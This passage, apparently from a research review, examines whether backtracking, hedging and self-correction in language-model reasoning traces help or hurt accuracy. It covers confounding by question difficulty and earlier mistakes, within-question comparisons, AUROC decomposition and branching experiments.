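d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for something more dramatic than a recheck, the "Aha!" moment in which a model drops a failing approach and finds one that works. They trained Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning and saved copies, called checkpoints, every 50 steps, up to 20 per model. They collected more than a million traces on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. A question q has an "Aha!" moment at checkpoint k if:

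- at every earlier checkpoint, the chance of a right answer to q was below δ₁;
- at every earlier checkpoint, the chance of a shift in reasoning on q was below δ₂;
- at checkpoint k, P(correct | shift) − P(correct) is greater than δ₃.

All three thresholds are normally 0.125. With eight attempts per question, this means no earlier checkpoint can have answered the question correctly even once. The detector flagged 1.79% of samples. That rate is low largely because the definition excludes every question the model could already sometimes answer, so it is little evidence of whether ordinary shifts are useful.

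Ordinary shifts were also uncommon. The smallest Qwen model made one in 2.65% of its mathematics attempts. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same question, those with a shift were 8.3 percentage points less likely to be right. Even if the shifts caused all of that difference, preventing them would raise overall accuracy by only about 0.2 points (2.65% of 8.3). On crosswords, attempts with a shift were slightly more likely to be right, but the difference could be due to chance. The Rush Hour results are uninformative because the model solved almost none of the puzzles.

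However, these models had little room to change their reasoning midway. The mathematics prompt limited the output to 750 tokens, whereas the models in *First Try Matters* wrote thousands. In tests with matched prompts, DeepSeek-R1 got about 53% of MATH-500 right, while Chen and colleagues recorded 96.3% on problems from the same source. The token limit probably explains the gap. Shifts may be more common and more useful in traces of normal length.

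### Steps that barely affect the answer

Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley tried to measure the effect of each step directly. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, treat every sentence as a step. They alter a step by adding a small random amount to its numbers, or delete it if it has none. Then they end the reasoning at that point, make the model answer at once, and record the probability of y*, the answer it gives after the full trace. They do this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered:

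N = P(y* | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, step altered)

S = P(y* | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps altered, step altered)

True-Thinking Score = (|N| + |S|) / 2

N measures whether the model needs the step when everything before it is sound, and S measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier work is unreliable. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of y* from 98% to 97% in the first case and from 30% to 26% in the second. The score is then (0.01 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.025.

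Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it has minimal effect. They count steps that score 0.005 or less, which means an average change of at most half a percentage point. On the MATH competition problems, nearly 60% of steps by Qwen3.6-35B met this threshold, as did about 35% of those by the roughly trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some decorative steps were self-checks. In one, Nemotron3-Nano verified a simplified trigonometric expression, and altering the check changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion.

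This is the best evidence that a model can write a check without using it, but it doesn't show that checks are useless. Most of the low-scoring steps were ordinary calculations, so low scores aren't specific to self-checking. A check written after the model has settled on an answer can hardly change that answer's probability, even if it would have exposed an error had there been one.

Forcing an immediate answer also leaves out the main way a check could matter. If a recalculation gives a different number, the model would normally generate more steps to resolve the mismatch, but here it can't. Chen and colleagues did let the model continue. For ten questions, they replaced steps with incompatible ones, had the model rewrite the rest of the trace, and estimated from 0 to 1 how necessary each step was to the original success. The average was 0.41, which is well above zero, although the two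 scales aren't comparable.

The score also doesn't show whether a step helps or harms, because it uses absolute values and is based on the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. It can identify steps with little immediate influence, but it can't distinguish a correction from a mistake.

Zhao and colleagues also found that a check the model ignores can contain useful information. They altered the earlier steps so that the model gave a wrong answer even though its check was correct. They then edited the model's internal activity during the check and got it to give the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases.

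### Averages that hide opposite effects

The no-effect view claims that the behaviour never makes a difference, which is a stronger claim than that its average effect is near zero. Suppose that one check in ten raises the chance of success by 30 points, three in ten lower it by 10 points, and the rest do nothing. The average effect is zero, but a model that kept only the helpful checks would gain an average of 3 points per original check.

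A small change in average accuracy can hide many changes to individual answers. In a second pass, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told the smallest Qwen model to reconsider its answers. On crosswords, accuracy rose by only 0.45 points, but one answer in eight changed, with 5,380 going from wrong to right and 5,004 from right to wrong. On mathematics, the same instruction corrected 50,574 answers and made 23,500 correct ones wrong.

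The crossword answers may have changed because the instruction helped in some cases and hurt in nearly as many others, or because the model's answers vary randomly between attempts. A model that gets a question right half the time will often change its answer on a second attempt, whatever the prompt. A second attempt without the instruction would show how many of the changes were due to chance.

If the instruction helps in some situations, it should be possible to identify them in advance, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried to do so using entropy. In the fifth of mathematics attempts with the highest average entropy, reconsidering raised accuracy from 19.7% to 35.1%. In the others, it raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.8%. Part of the larger gain may come from selection, because selecting for high entropy favours first attempts that went unusually badly, and a plain second attempt would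 tend to do better.

Their regressions hold the question and the correctness of the first answer fixed. In a follow-up with 500 problems and three differently worded instructions, a one-standard-deviation rise in entropy more than doubled the odds of a correct second answer. In the much larger main dataset, it raised them by only 2%, which could be due to chance. For Llama, the odds fell by 7%. Reconsidering may help where the model is uncertain, but the evidence is inconsistent.

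Continuing traces from the same point with and without the behaviour could distinguish help or harm from chance, but only with many runs. With eight runs of each kind and a 50% chance of success, random variation alone gives the difference in success rates a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, as large as most effects worth looking for. With 200 runs of each kind, the standard deviation falls to 5 points.

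## How much of the correlation item difficulty explains

Item difficulty alone can produce a large correlation between backtracking and failure. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at easy questions and 100 at hard ones, and backtracks in 20 of the easy attempts and 80 of the hard ones. Its accuracy is 90% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, whether or not it backtracks. Across all 200 attempts, its accuracy is 42% when it backtracks and 78% when it doesn't.

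| Questions | Right with backtracking | Right without backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hard | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 42 of 100 (42%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

Over all questions, attempts with backtracking are 36 points less accurate, although backtracking has no effect at either difficulty level. The gap comes entirely from the mix of questions, because hard questions make up 80% of the attempts with backtracking and only 20% of the others. Accuracy is 60 points lower on hard questions, so the gap is 0.6 × 60 = 36 points. If both groups had the same half-and-half mix of hard and easy questions, as in the formula for P(correct | do(B)), both would get 60% right.

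The same mix of easy and hard questions can hide a benefit. If backtracking raised accuracy by five percentage points on both easy and hard questions, 19 of the 20 easy attempts with backtracking would succeed, and 28 of the 80 hard ones. Accuracy with backtracking would then be 47%, still 31 points below the 78% without it. Even if every easy attempt with backtracking succeeded, backtracking would have to raise accuracy on hard questions from 30% to 72.5% to close the gap.

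Real models also hedge more when a question is harder for them. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) gave the same image-based mathematics questions to reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL of different sizes. The 2-billion-parameter version expressed doubt in 66.7% of its attempts. The 32-billion-parameter version, for which the questions were easier, did so in 43.7%.

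### Ways of holding difficulty fixed

The simplest way to control for difficulty is to compare attempts at questions that people have rated equally difficult. Problems in the MATH benchmark, for example, have difficulty levels from one to five. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sorted 100 attempts at each problem by length and found that, at level five, reasoning models' shorter attempts were clearly more accurate.

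Problems at the same level can still differ greatly in difficulty, and the levels reflect how hard problems are for people. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Yigit Utku Bulut used the human difficulty level, the topic and a few features of the problem's text to predict the success of two small models. On held-out problems, the AUROC was 1.0 for Gemma-4 and 0.69 for Ministral-3. There were only 16 or 17 problems per model, but the difference suggests that a difficulty scale can suit one model much better than another. Devic and colleagues' levels, which a language model assigned, have the same weakness.

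Using human data to estimate a question's difficulty can reverse a result. Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* compared how long people and models took on the same questions about logical relations. When Wang compared models only with one another, right answers had longer traces than wrong answers to the same question. When the estimate of each question's typical length also included a much larger set of human response times, wrong answers had the longer traces. Each model made only five to eight errors, so neither result is secure.

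Pass rates measure difficulty for the model itself. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten attempts per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter models. They called a question easy if the model got all ten right, hard if it got none right, and medium otherwise. Ten attempts leave a lot to chance, since a model that has an 80% chance of being right on each attempt will get all ten right about 11% of the time.

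Pass rates also depend on the behaviours under study. If backtracking caused errors, it would lower the pass rates of questions that provoked a lot of it, and adjusting for pass rate would hide some of the harm. Su and colleagues raise this problem for response length, noting that long responses might introduce errors and make a question look harder than it is.

An attempt's own result also affects the question's pass rate, but Bulut points out that excluding that result creates a different distortion. If six of ten attempts are right, each right attempt has five successes among the other nine, and each wrong attempt has six. The wrong attempts therefore always appear to come from a slightly easier question.

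Question fixed effects avoid the need to measure difficulty at all. The regression gives every question q its own constant:

correct = α_q + β × behaviour + error

The constant α_q absorbs everything that stays the same across attempts at a question, including the topic, the wording and whether the model saw the question in training, so the estimate of β depends only on differences between those attempts. Feng and colleagues' within-question correlations follow the same principle. Fixed effects don't remove anything that varies between attempts, such as an early mistake in one of them.

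Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question also uses less of the data. Researchers have to drop any question the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because there is nothing to compare. In a public dataset that Bulut analysed, with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, 22 problems accounted for 94% of the failures. The results describe only the remaining questions, which are of middling difficulty for that model. If hedging made a model fail a question every time, this method would not detect it.

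Researchers can instead compare accuracy on each question with and without the behaviour, which requires only that the behaviour varies between attempts. This keeps questions the model always solves, but their difference in accuracy is zero, so they pull the average towards zero. Two studies of the same attempts could therefore report effects of different sizes only because one kept these questions and the other dropped them.

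Mixed models treat each α_q as a random draw from a normal distribution, so the estimate for a question with few attempts relies partly on data from the other questions. The usual version assumes that a question's difficulty is unrelated to how often the behaviour occurs, but this is in doubt. The economist Yair Mundlak's correction adds each question's average rate of the behaviour to the regression, which separates the association within questions from the association between them.

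Wang applied this correction to the visual puzzles of H-ARC, with time spent as the outcome. On the same puzzle, successful attempts took longer than failed ones (+0.24 on a log scale). But people solved easy puzzles faster and more often, which gave a slope of −0.54 between puzzles. The two nearly cancelled, so the raw data showed almost no relation between time and success.

For the models, the slope was −0.23 within puzzles and −1.21 between them. This means that correct attempts had traces about 21% shorter than wrong attempts at the same puzzle, while puzzles that every model solved had traces about 70% shorter than puzzles that none of them solved. Difficulty therefore explained much, but not all, of the link between long traces and failure.

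Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, extend them to include trace length. For model i and question j, they assume:

P(correct) = Φ(a_j θ_i + b_j)

log(length) ~ Normal(ω_j − φ_j τ_i, σ_j²)

Here θ_i is the model's ability and τ_i is its speed, and the two may be correlated. Φ converts a score into a probability. The parameter b_j is higher for easier questions, and a_j measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The question's typical log length is ω_j, φ_j measures how much length depends on the model's speed, and σ_j² is the remaining variance.

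Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to answers from more than 80 open language models on four sets of competition problems. More capable language models tended to write longer traces. Including trace length reduced the average error in predicting whether a language model would get a new question right from 0.269 to 0.183.

However, the equations assume that length and correctness are independent once the language model's traits and the question are fixed, so they can't be used to test whether longer attempts at the same question are more often wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some language models write long but wrong traces on hard questions, which may violate their assumptions. To estimate the effect of backtracking, researchers would need to add a term for it to the first equation and fit the equations to repeated attempts.

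### Whether to control for length as well

Many studies also control for trace length. It makes sense to control for the length of the text before a backtrack, because an attempt that has already run long may be going badly, which could cause both the backtrack and the failure.

A backtrack may cause the text that follows it, so controlling for the length of that text can hide the harm the backtrack does. Suppose each backtrack adds 1,000 tokens, and each extra 1,000 tokens lowers the chance of success by five points because the model has more opportunities to go wrong. Each backtrack then lowers the chance of success by five points, but a comparison between attempts of the same total length would show no effect, because it holds fixed the length through which backtracking does its harm.

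Such a comparison can also pair attempts that differ in other ways. Of two 5,000-token attempts, one may have used 2,000 tokens on a branch it abandoned and solved the problem in the remaining 3,000, while the second may have needed all 5,000 because it took a longer route. Any difference in accuracy between them could come from the route as well as the backtracking.

Su and colleagues stopped every attempt at about 8,000 tokens, so an attempt that reached the limit before finishing usually failed regardless of what it contained. On MATH, the DeepSeek model's wrong attempts averaged 6,521 tokens and its correct ones 2,907, which suggests that many of the wrong attempts hit the limit.

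Accuracy also does not fall steadily with length. When Su and colleagues ranked the ten attempts at each question from shortest to longest, the DeepSeek model was most accurate on its second-shortest attempts for MATH and its fourth-shortest for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A regression that assumes a straight-line relationship would not fit this pattern, so its estimated effect of hedging or backtracking could include part of the effect of length.

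### Prediction within and between questions

Difficulty affects AUROCs in the same way as differences in accuracy. Some of the right–wrong pairs behind an AUROC come from the same question, and others come from different questions. Bulut separates the two:

AUROC (pooled) = λ × AUROC (within questions) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (between questions)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts answer the same question. A score that depends only on the question, such as its difficulty, is the same for every attempt at that question. Every within-question pair is therefore a tie, so the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5.

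In the made-up example, suppose the 100 easy attempts are all at one question and the 100 hard ones all at another. As a predictor of correctness, the absence of backtracking then has an AUROC of 0.50 within questions and 0.77 between them. About 31% of the pairs of correct and incorrect attempts are within questions, so the pooled AUROC is 0.31 × 0.50 + 0.69 × 0.77, or about 0.69. Backtracking therefore helps predict errors in the pooled data, even though it doesn't help distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question.

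In real datasets λ is usually much smaller. It is 0 if there is only one attempt per question. If a model solves each of 100 questions exactly half the time, λ is 1/100, however many attempts there are. A pooled AUROC can therefore be high even if a signal contains no information about the individual attempt.

Joey David had predicted a model's success from its internal state after four tokens of reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut tested whether item difficulty explained this result by training a similar probe on the public dataset of 128 MATH problems, with attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts, its AUROC was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527), no better than guessing. It was also at chance within problems at nine later points, up to 512 tokens.

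The probe had mainly learned to recognize which problems were hard. Its pooled AUROC fell to about 0.55 by the 32nd token, so even this information faded as the model wrote more. Bulut also ranked attempts without using the trace, by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This ranking had an AUROC of 0.981 on the same attempts and 0.873 on 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at other problems, even though for most of those problems the ranking could use only one other attempt.

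A probe trained to ignore differences between problems detected some information about individual attempts, scoring 0.556 within problems after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first.

These results show that a high pooled AUROC is weak evidence about individual attempts. Pandey and colleagues' ratio of hedging to checking words, for example, could do much worse when comparing attempts at the same question. However, the results concern internal states early in a trace, before most hedging and backtracking has occurred, so they don't show that hedging is equally uninformative.

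### Hedging and self-correction at the same question

Nyandwi and colleagues measured several behaviours both ways. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, about half of them reasoning models. They used GPT-4o to label the behaviours in each trace. Their measure, Behavioral Lift, is the accuracy of attempts with a behaviour minus the accuracy of attempts without it.

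The pooled figures in the table come from eight language models answering logic, mathematics and general knowledge questions. The within-question figures come from two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained to reason at length and one standard, with eight attempts sampled at each of 250 MATH-500 problems. The researchers calculated the difference for each problem and averaged the results. All figures are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

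| Behaviour | Pooled | Same question, reasoning version | Same question, standard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 (−2.1 to +3.4) | −9.4 (−16.8 to −2.8) |
| Considering alternatives | +1.0 | +4.8 (+1.7 to +8.2) | +2.8 (−3.1 to +8.5) |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 (+20.3 to +33.4) | +7.8 (+3.5 to +12.1) |
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 (+25.4 to +36.3) | +51.8 (+45.3 to +58.2) |

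For the reasoning version, the link between hedging and failure disappeared, going from −13.9 points to +0.6. Two versions of a related model that answers questions about images gave similar results, with within-question figures for hedging of −1.7 and −0.4 points, neither clearly different from zero. Only the standard language model still did worse when it hedged.

These results suggest that difficulty explains much of the correlation for hedging, but they don't show that it explains all 13.9 points. The pooled figure covers eight models and three benchmarks, while the within-question figure covers one of each, so the two would differ somewhat even without controlling for difficulty. The within-question average also includes problems the model always solved, which contribute zero. The reasoning version was right 88% of the time in what appears to be the same set of attempts, so there were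 probably many of these problems.

The pooled figure is also distorted because it combines different kinds of model as well as different questions. The gap for hedging was −14.5 points among reasoning models and −24.4 among the others, but only −13.9 across all models. Reasoning models produced most of the hedged attempts and were more accurate than the others with or without hedging, which made hedged attempts look better in the combined data.

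The figures for self-correction are harder to trust, because GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it labelled the traces. This may have made it more likely to label a revision as a correction when the revision led to the right answer, which would inflate the 26.7 points. The confidence labels suggest that access to the answer did affect the labelling. By definition, a model's confidence fits its reasoning if it reasons badly and expresses suitable doubt, so some wrong attempts should get this label. GPT-4o gave it to 84.7% of right attempts and only 0.6% of wrong ones.

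Nyandwi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of three other judge models and found moderate to substantial agreement on the main behaviours. That agreement wouldn't reveal bias from access to the answers if the other judges had access to them too. Labels for hedging are probably less prone to this bias, since they depend mostly on phrases such as "I'm not sure".

In a small follow-up, the researchers told the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step. The share of MATH-500 attempts with hedging rose from 55.0% to 97.6%, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. So prompted hedging may reduce accuracy even where spontaneous hedging shows no link with failure. But the prompt also asked for caveats and notes of confusion, and any of these could have distracted the model.

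Two other studies still found more hedging in wrong answers after controlling for the question. One is Wang's comparison of traces on the visual puzzles. On the logical-relations questions, the estimated difference was nearly twice as large as on the puzzles, at 0.82 hedging markers per 1,000 characters, but it was too uncertain to rule out no difference or less hedging in wrong answers. Self-correction phrases, such as "scratch that", showed no clear difference on either task.

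Wang's regressions control for how hard each puzzle is for models in general and how much each model usually hedges. They don't control for how hard a puzzle is for a particular model, because each model attempted each puzzle only once. A model that finds a puzzle unusually difficult may hedge more than usual and also fail, so item difficulty could still explain the result.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling 100 attempts per question. They counted hedges such as "perhaps" and "might", and separately counted "however", "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm". In two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, both groups of words were more frequent relative to length in wrong attempts than in right attempts at the same question. Question difficulty can't explain this, so at least some models hedge more in attempts that fail for reasons other than difficulty.

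### Why within-question studies still disagree

Studies that compare attempts at the same question differ on whether self-correction and backtracking go with better or worse performance. Nyandwi and colleagues found that attempts with self-correction did better. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that attempts with a shift in reasoning did worse, and Feng and colleagues found the same for attempts with more abandoned steps.

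One reason is that some studies record whether a behaviour occurs, while others count how often it does. Suppose a model makes ten attempts of equal length at one question, five right and five wrong. Four of the right attempts contain one correction each, and the fifth contains none. Two of the wrong attempts contain ten each, and the other three contain none. Recording whether an attempt contains any corrections makes self-correction look helpful, because attempts with corrections are right 67% of the time (four of six), against 25% for the rest (one of four). Counting corrections makes it look harmful, because the wrong attempts average four and the right ones only 0.8.

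The studies also count different things. Nyandwi and colleagues count any revision of an earlier step, including the correction of a small arithmetic slip. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro count only material changes of plan, which a model is more likely to make when an attempt is going badly. A count of the word "wait" includes doubts that lead to no revision.

Even with a single definition, the sign of the correlation could vary because only some attempts at the same question contain an early mistake. An attempt without a correction may have needed none, or it may contain an uncorrected error. How attempts with and without corrections compare depends on how common each of these cases is.

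Suppose a model corrects half of its early mistakes on a question, and its attempts succeed 95% of the time with no early mistake, 70% with a corrected one, and 10% with an uncorrected one. Correcting a mistake always raises the chance of success by 60 points, but the difference in success rate between attempts with and without a correction depends on how often the model makes an early mistake.

| Attempts with an early mistake | Accuracy with a correction | Accuracy without a correction | Difference |
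|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 86% | −16 points |
| 60% | 70% | 59% | +11 points |

Self-correction looks harmful when mistakes are rare, because most attempts without a correction were sound from the start, and helpful when mistakes are common, because many of those attempts contain an error the model missed. Nyandwi and colleagues' data fit this account. Among attempts in which GPT-4o found at least one failure of reasoning, those with self-correction were right 39 points more often than those without, compared with 12.4 points among all attempts by the language models. However, the 39-point gap also covers the image-based models, and GPT-4o also knew the correct answer when it looked for failures.

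## Whether an earlier mistake in the same attempt explains the rest

Comparing attempts at the same question holds difficulty fixed, but one attempt may contain an early mistake that another avoids. If that mistake makes the model more likely both to backtrack and to fail, backtracking can correlate with failure across these attempts without causing it.

Suppose a model attempts one question 200 times and makes an early mistake in 100 of those attempts. It backtracks in 80 of the attempts with an early mistake and in 10 of the attempts without one.

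| Attempts | Right with backtracking | Right without backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| With an early slip | 32 of 80 (40%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Clean | 9 of 10 (90%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| All | 41 of 90 (45.6%) | 83 of 110 (75.5%) |

Overall, attempts with backtracking succeed about 30 points less often. Yet backtracking raises the chance of success by 30 points after a slip and makes no difference in attempts without one. A developer who saw only the bottom row might forbid backtracking. Every attempt with a slip would then have a 10% chance of success, and the overall success rate would fall from 62% (124 of 200) to 50% (100 of 200).

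This prediction depends on the slipped attempts being otherwise alike, so that without backtracking the 80 would have done as badly as the 20. If the model backtracks mostly after trivial slips, the 80 might have succeeded 40% of the time anyway, and forbidding backtracking would change nothing. If it backtracks mostly after slips that would otherwise ruin the attempt, the 80 might never have succeeded without backtracking, and the overall rate would fall to 46%. All three cases produce the same table, so sorting attempts into slipped and clean isn't enough to distinguish them.

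### Confounding by indication

Medical researchers call this problem confounding by indication, where an indication is the reason for giving a treatment. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* describes how it arises in intensive care. Doctors choose treatments partly by how ill a patient is, so hospital records can link a treatment to bad outcomes only because the sickest patients received it. *Do Treatment Quality Indicators Predict Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Diabetes?* adjusts for this using characteristics such as patients' age, how long they have had diabetes and which drugs they already take.

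A mistake in a reasoning trace corresponds to a disease, and backtracking corresponds to the treatment. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for junior researchers, recommends measuring the severity of the disease where possible. For a trace, that would mean labelling each mistake and estimating how much damage it would do. The guide also recommends active-comparator designs, which compare patients taking different drugs for the same condition. Researchers could similarly compare attempts that backtrack after a mistake with attempts that respond to the same kind of mistake in another way, such as recomputing the step.

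It is hard to judge from the text how serious a mistake is, because some mistakes hardly matter. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted an error in one step of a correct trace, cut the trace there and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B-IT, a standard 9-billion-parameter model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kinds of error differed between tasks, but this probably explains little of the gap, because only 6.5% of continuations went wrong when Jia and Mu planted verbal errors in school mathematics problems.

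On school mathematics, their judge model labelled 94.5% of continuations as "silent bypass", meaning the continuation reached the right answer without acknowledging the error, and only 1.6% as explicit self-correction. If natural slips behave the same way, the example's 10% success rate for attempts with a slip and no backtracking would be far too low for easy questions, and there would be few wrong answers left for backtracking to fix.

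The labels depend heavily on the judge's instructions, though. Across all three sets of tasks, the share of successful continuations labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on which of four versions of the prompt was used. Where two human annotators disagreed with the original labels, it was mostly because they found no explicit correction in continuations that the judge had labelled as self-correction. Planted errors may also be easier to ignore than a model's own, since the trace before them is sound.

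### When models backtrack

If models backtrack in response to mistakes, the timing may indicate what kind of problem an attempt has. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi grouped backtracks into bursts, in which each backtrack starts within 500 words of the one before. At their moderate thresholds, Qwen3-8B's correct attempts at the 2024 AIME problems averaged 1.8 to 1.9 bursts of two or more backtracks, while its wrong attempts averaged 4.7 to 4.8. These bursts contained about 70% to 73% of the backtracks in correct attempts and 92% to 93% of those in wrong ones.

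In one of the wrong attempts, the model concludes that an equation has no solution, then notices that this contradicts a theorem it has relied on. It suspects an error in its first steps, then decides that it must have expanded a power incorrectly. The researchers labeled four backtracks in a row. The model's final answer is 134 instead of 110. The contradiction was already in the work before these backtracks, so they didn't cause the problem, though they didn't fix it either.

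Wrong attempts also had more bursts in all of the other eleven combinations of model and dataset. The difference was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen3-8B averaged 1.05 bursts in wrong attempts and 0.77 in correct ones.

Much of the difference in these counts reflects length. Wrong attempts at the 2024 problems had a median length of 14,898 words, about 2.6 times the 5,752 for correct ones. They also had about 2.5 times as many bursts, so bursts were about equally frequent per word. Length is a weaker explanation for the clustering near the end, because the researchers compared the share of steps that were backtracks at the same relative position. But a model usually stops once it has settled on an answer, so the end of a correct attempt should contain few backtracks whether or not backtracking causes errors. The main comparisons also pool all the problems, so more of the wrong attempts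 come from hard problems.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also tested whether the pattern of backtracks could identify failing attempts while they were still running. After 2,000 words, their score flagged 21.7% of attempts at the 2024 problems, but accuracy among the rest was 73.5%, almost the same as the 73.2% for all attempts. After 12,000 words, dropping the flagged attempts raised accuracy to 79.4%, but dropping every attempt longer than 12,000 words raised it to 80.6%. Early backtracking was therefore almost useless as a warning. One would expect this if many early backtracks repair slips or change nothing, and it counts against the idea that each backtrack makes failure more likely.

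### What comes before a backtrack

The state of an attempt can confound the comparison only if something in that state makes backtracking more likely. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* found that 3% to 10% of the chunks in a trace backtrack, and that backtracking is strongly autocorrelated, meaning that a chunk is more likely to backtrack if the chunks just before it did. Surface features of the text identified backtracking with an AUROC of up to 0.80. Probes of the model's internal states did better, including at predicting whether the next step would begin to backtrack.

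The best probe caught 47% of the backtracks when set to give false alarms on 5% of the other chunks. If one chunk in twenty backtracks, about a third of the probe's alarms would be correct. So a model's internal state contains advance information about backtracking, but far from enough to predict every instance.

*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) identified internal features that precede and predict the word "wait" in a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Changing these features changes how the model reasons afterwards. A confounder that influenced both the "wait" and the later reasoning would behave this way, although some of the features' influence on that reasoning may pass through the "wait" itself.

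Cheng and colleagues measured a similar effect at the points where a model proposes an answer. They added a sentence asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and computed the average difference in internal activity between high and low ratings. Subtracting this difference at the end of a proposed answer raised the probability of a word like "wait" or "but" coming next by 36 to 42 percentage points in three models. Adding it lowered the probability by 22 to 34 points.

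The ratings were only weakly related to whether the model stopped or went on, with a rank correlation of 0.22 within attempts. The highest possible value was about 0.57, because few of the proposals were final. Adjusting for a model's stated confidence would therefore probably leave much of the confounding in place.

### Branching from the same point

Researchers can copy the state of an attempt instead of measuring it, by having the model continue many times from exactly the same text. All the continuations then start with the same mistakes and the same internal state.

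Because the model picks its next token partly at random, whether a continuation begins with a backtrack is a matter of chance, like the assignment of patients to treatments in a randomized trial. If continuations that begin with a backtrack succeed more often than the others, an earlier mistake cannot explain the difference, because all the continuations follow the same mistake. In the example with 200 attempts, branching just after a slip would give success rates of 40% with a backtrack and 10% without one if the slipped attempts really were alike. If the model mostly noticed trivial slips, branching would show a smaller effect or none.

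The comparison remains fair only if researchers classify each continuation by its opening, so that the outcome can't influence the label. The method can also require a lot of computation. At a point where the model backtracks 2% of the time, 1,000 continuations would contain only about 20 backtracks. The result for one point in one trace applies only to that point, so researchers need to test many points, and they can't take them only from wrong attempts, as Feng and colleagues did in their deletion experiment.

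Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied branching to every kind of sentence. They chose ten competition problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong attempt at each. For each sentence, they ran 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. From the second set they used only those in which the new sentence had a clearly different meaning. The importance of a sentence is the divergence between the two distributions of final answers a:

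importance = Σ P(a | replaced) × log [P(a | replaced) / P(a | kept)]

On average, sentences that make plans or manage uncertainty (which includes backtracking) were more important than sentences that recall facts or calculate. But when the researchers made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. Immediate answers leave out the work that a backtrack leads to. Zhao and colleagues' scores may understate the influence of backtracking for the same reason.

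This is good evidence that backtracking has an effect, at least before the model settles on an answer (Bogdan and colleagues excluded later sentences). It doesn't show whether the effect is good or bad, because a sentence has the same importance, 0.22, whether it raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 80% or lowers it from 50% to 20%. The category also mixes backtracking with expressions of confusion, and 20 attempts are too few for firm conclusions about each.

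Replacing an expression of doubt once may also underestimate its effect, or make it look as if it had none, because the model can express the same doubt again two sentences later. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is, meaning how persistently its content returns after it is removed.

### Continuing compared with stopping

Chu, Kong and colleagues used branching to measure both repair and damage in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026). They froze Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B traces on school and competition mathematics every 256 tokens. At each point, they compared the model's immediate answer with its answers after four continuations of 256 tokens. The table gives the results for problems set aside for testing.

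| Model | Wrong answers corrected by one continuation | Right answers spoiled by one continuation | Wrong answers corrected by at least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.6% | 1.4% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18.9% | 1.9% | 26.0% |

With these rates, the break-even rule for checking (p·r > (1 − p)·h) implies that continuing helps on average if more than about 5% of Qwen's current answers are wrong, or 9% of DeepSeek's. Judging by the group sizes, about 13% of Qwen's and 18% of DeepSeek's were wrong, so more reasoning helped on average.

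But the continuations include everything the model writes next, and much of that is ordinary calculation. A wrong answer after 256 tokens may only mean that the model hasn't finished, in which case the "correction" is the rest of the solution. The rates therefore don't measure the effect of a backtrack.

The last column also contradicts the assumption that attempts with a mistake are all alike. If every wrong answer by Qwen had the same 26.6% chance of correction, at least one of four continuations would succeed in 71% of cases (1 − 0.734⁴). The actual figure was half that. For DeepSeek, the same calculation gives 57%, but the actual figure was 26.0%. A minority of wrong answers must therefore account for most of the recoveries, while the rest hardly ever recover within 256 tokens. Differences between problems explain some of this variation.

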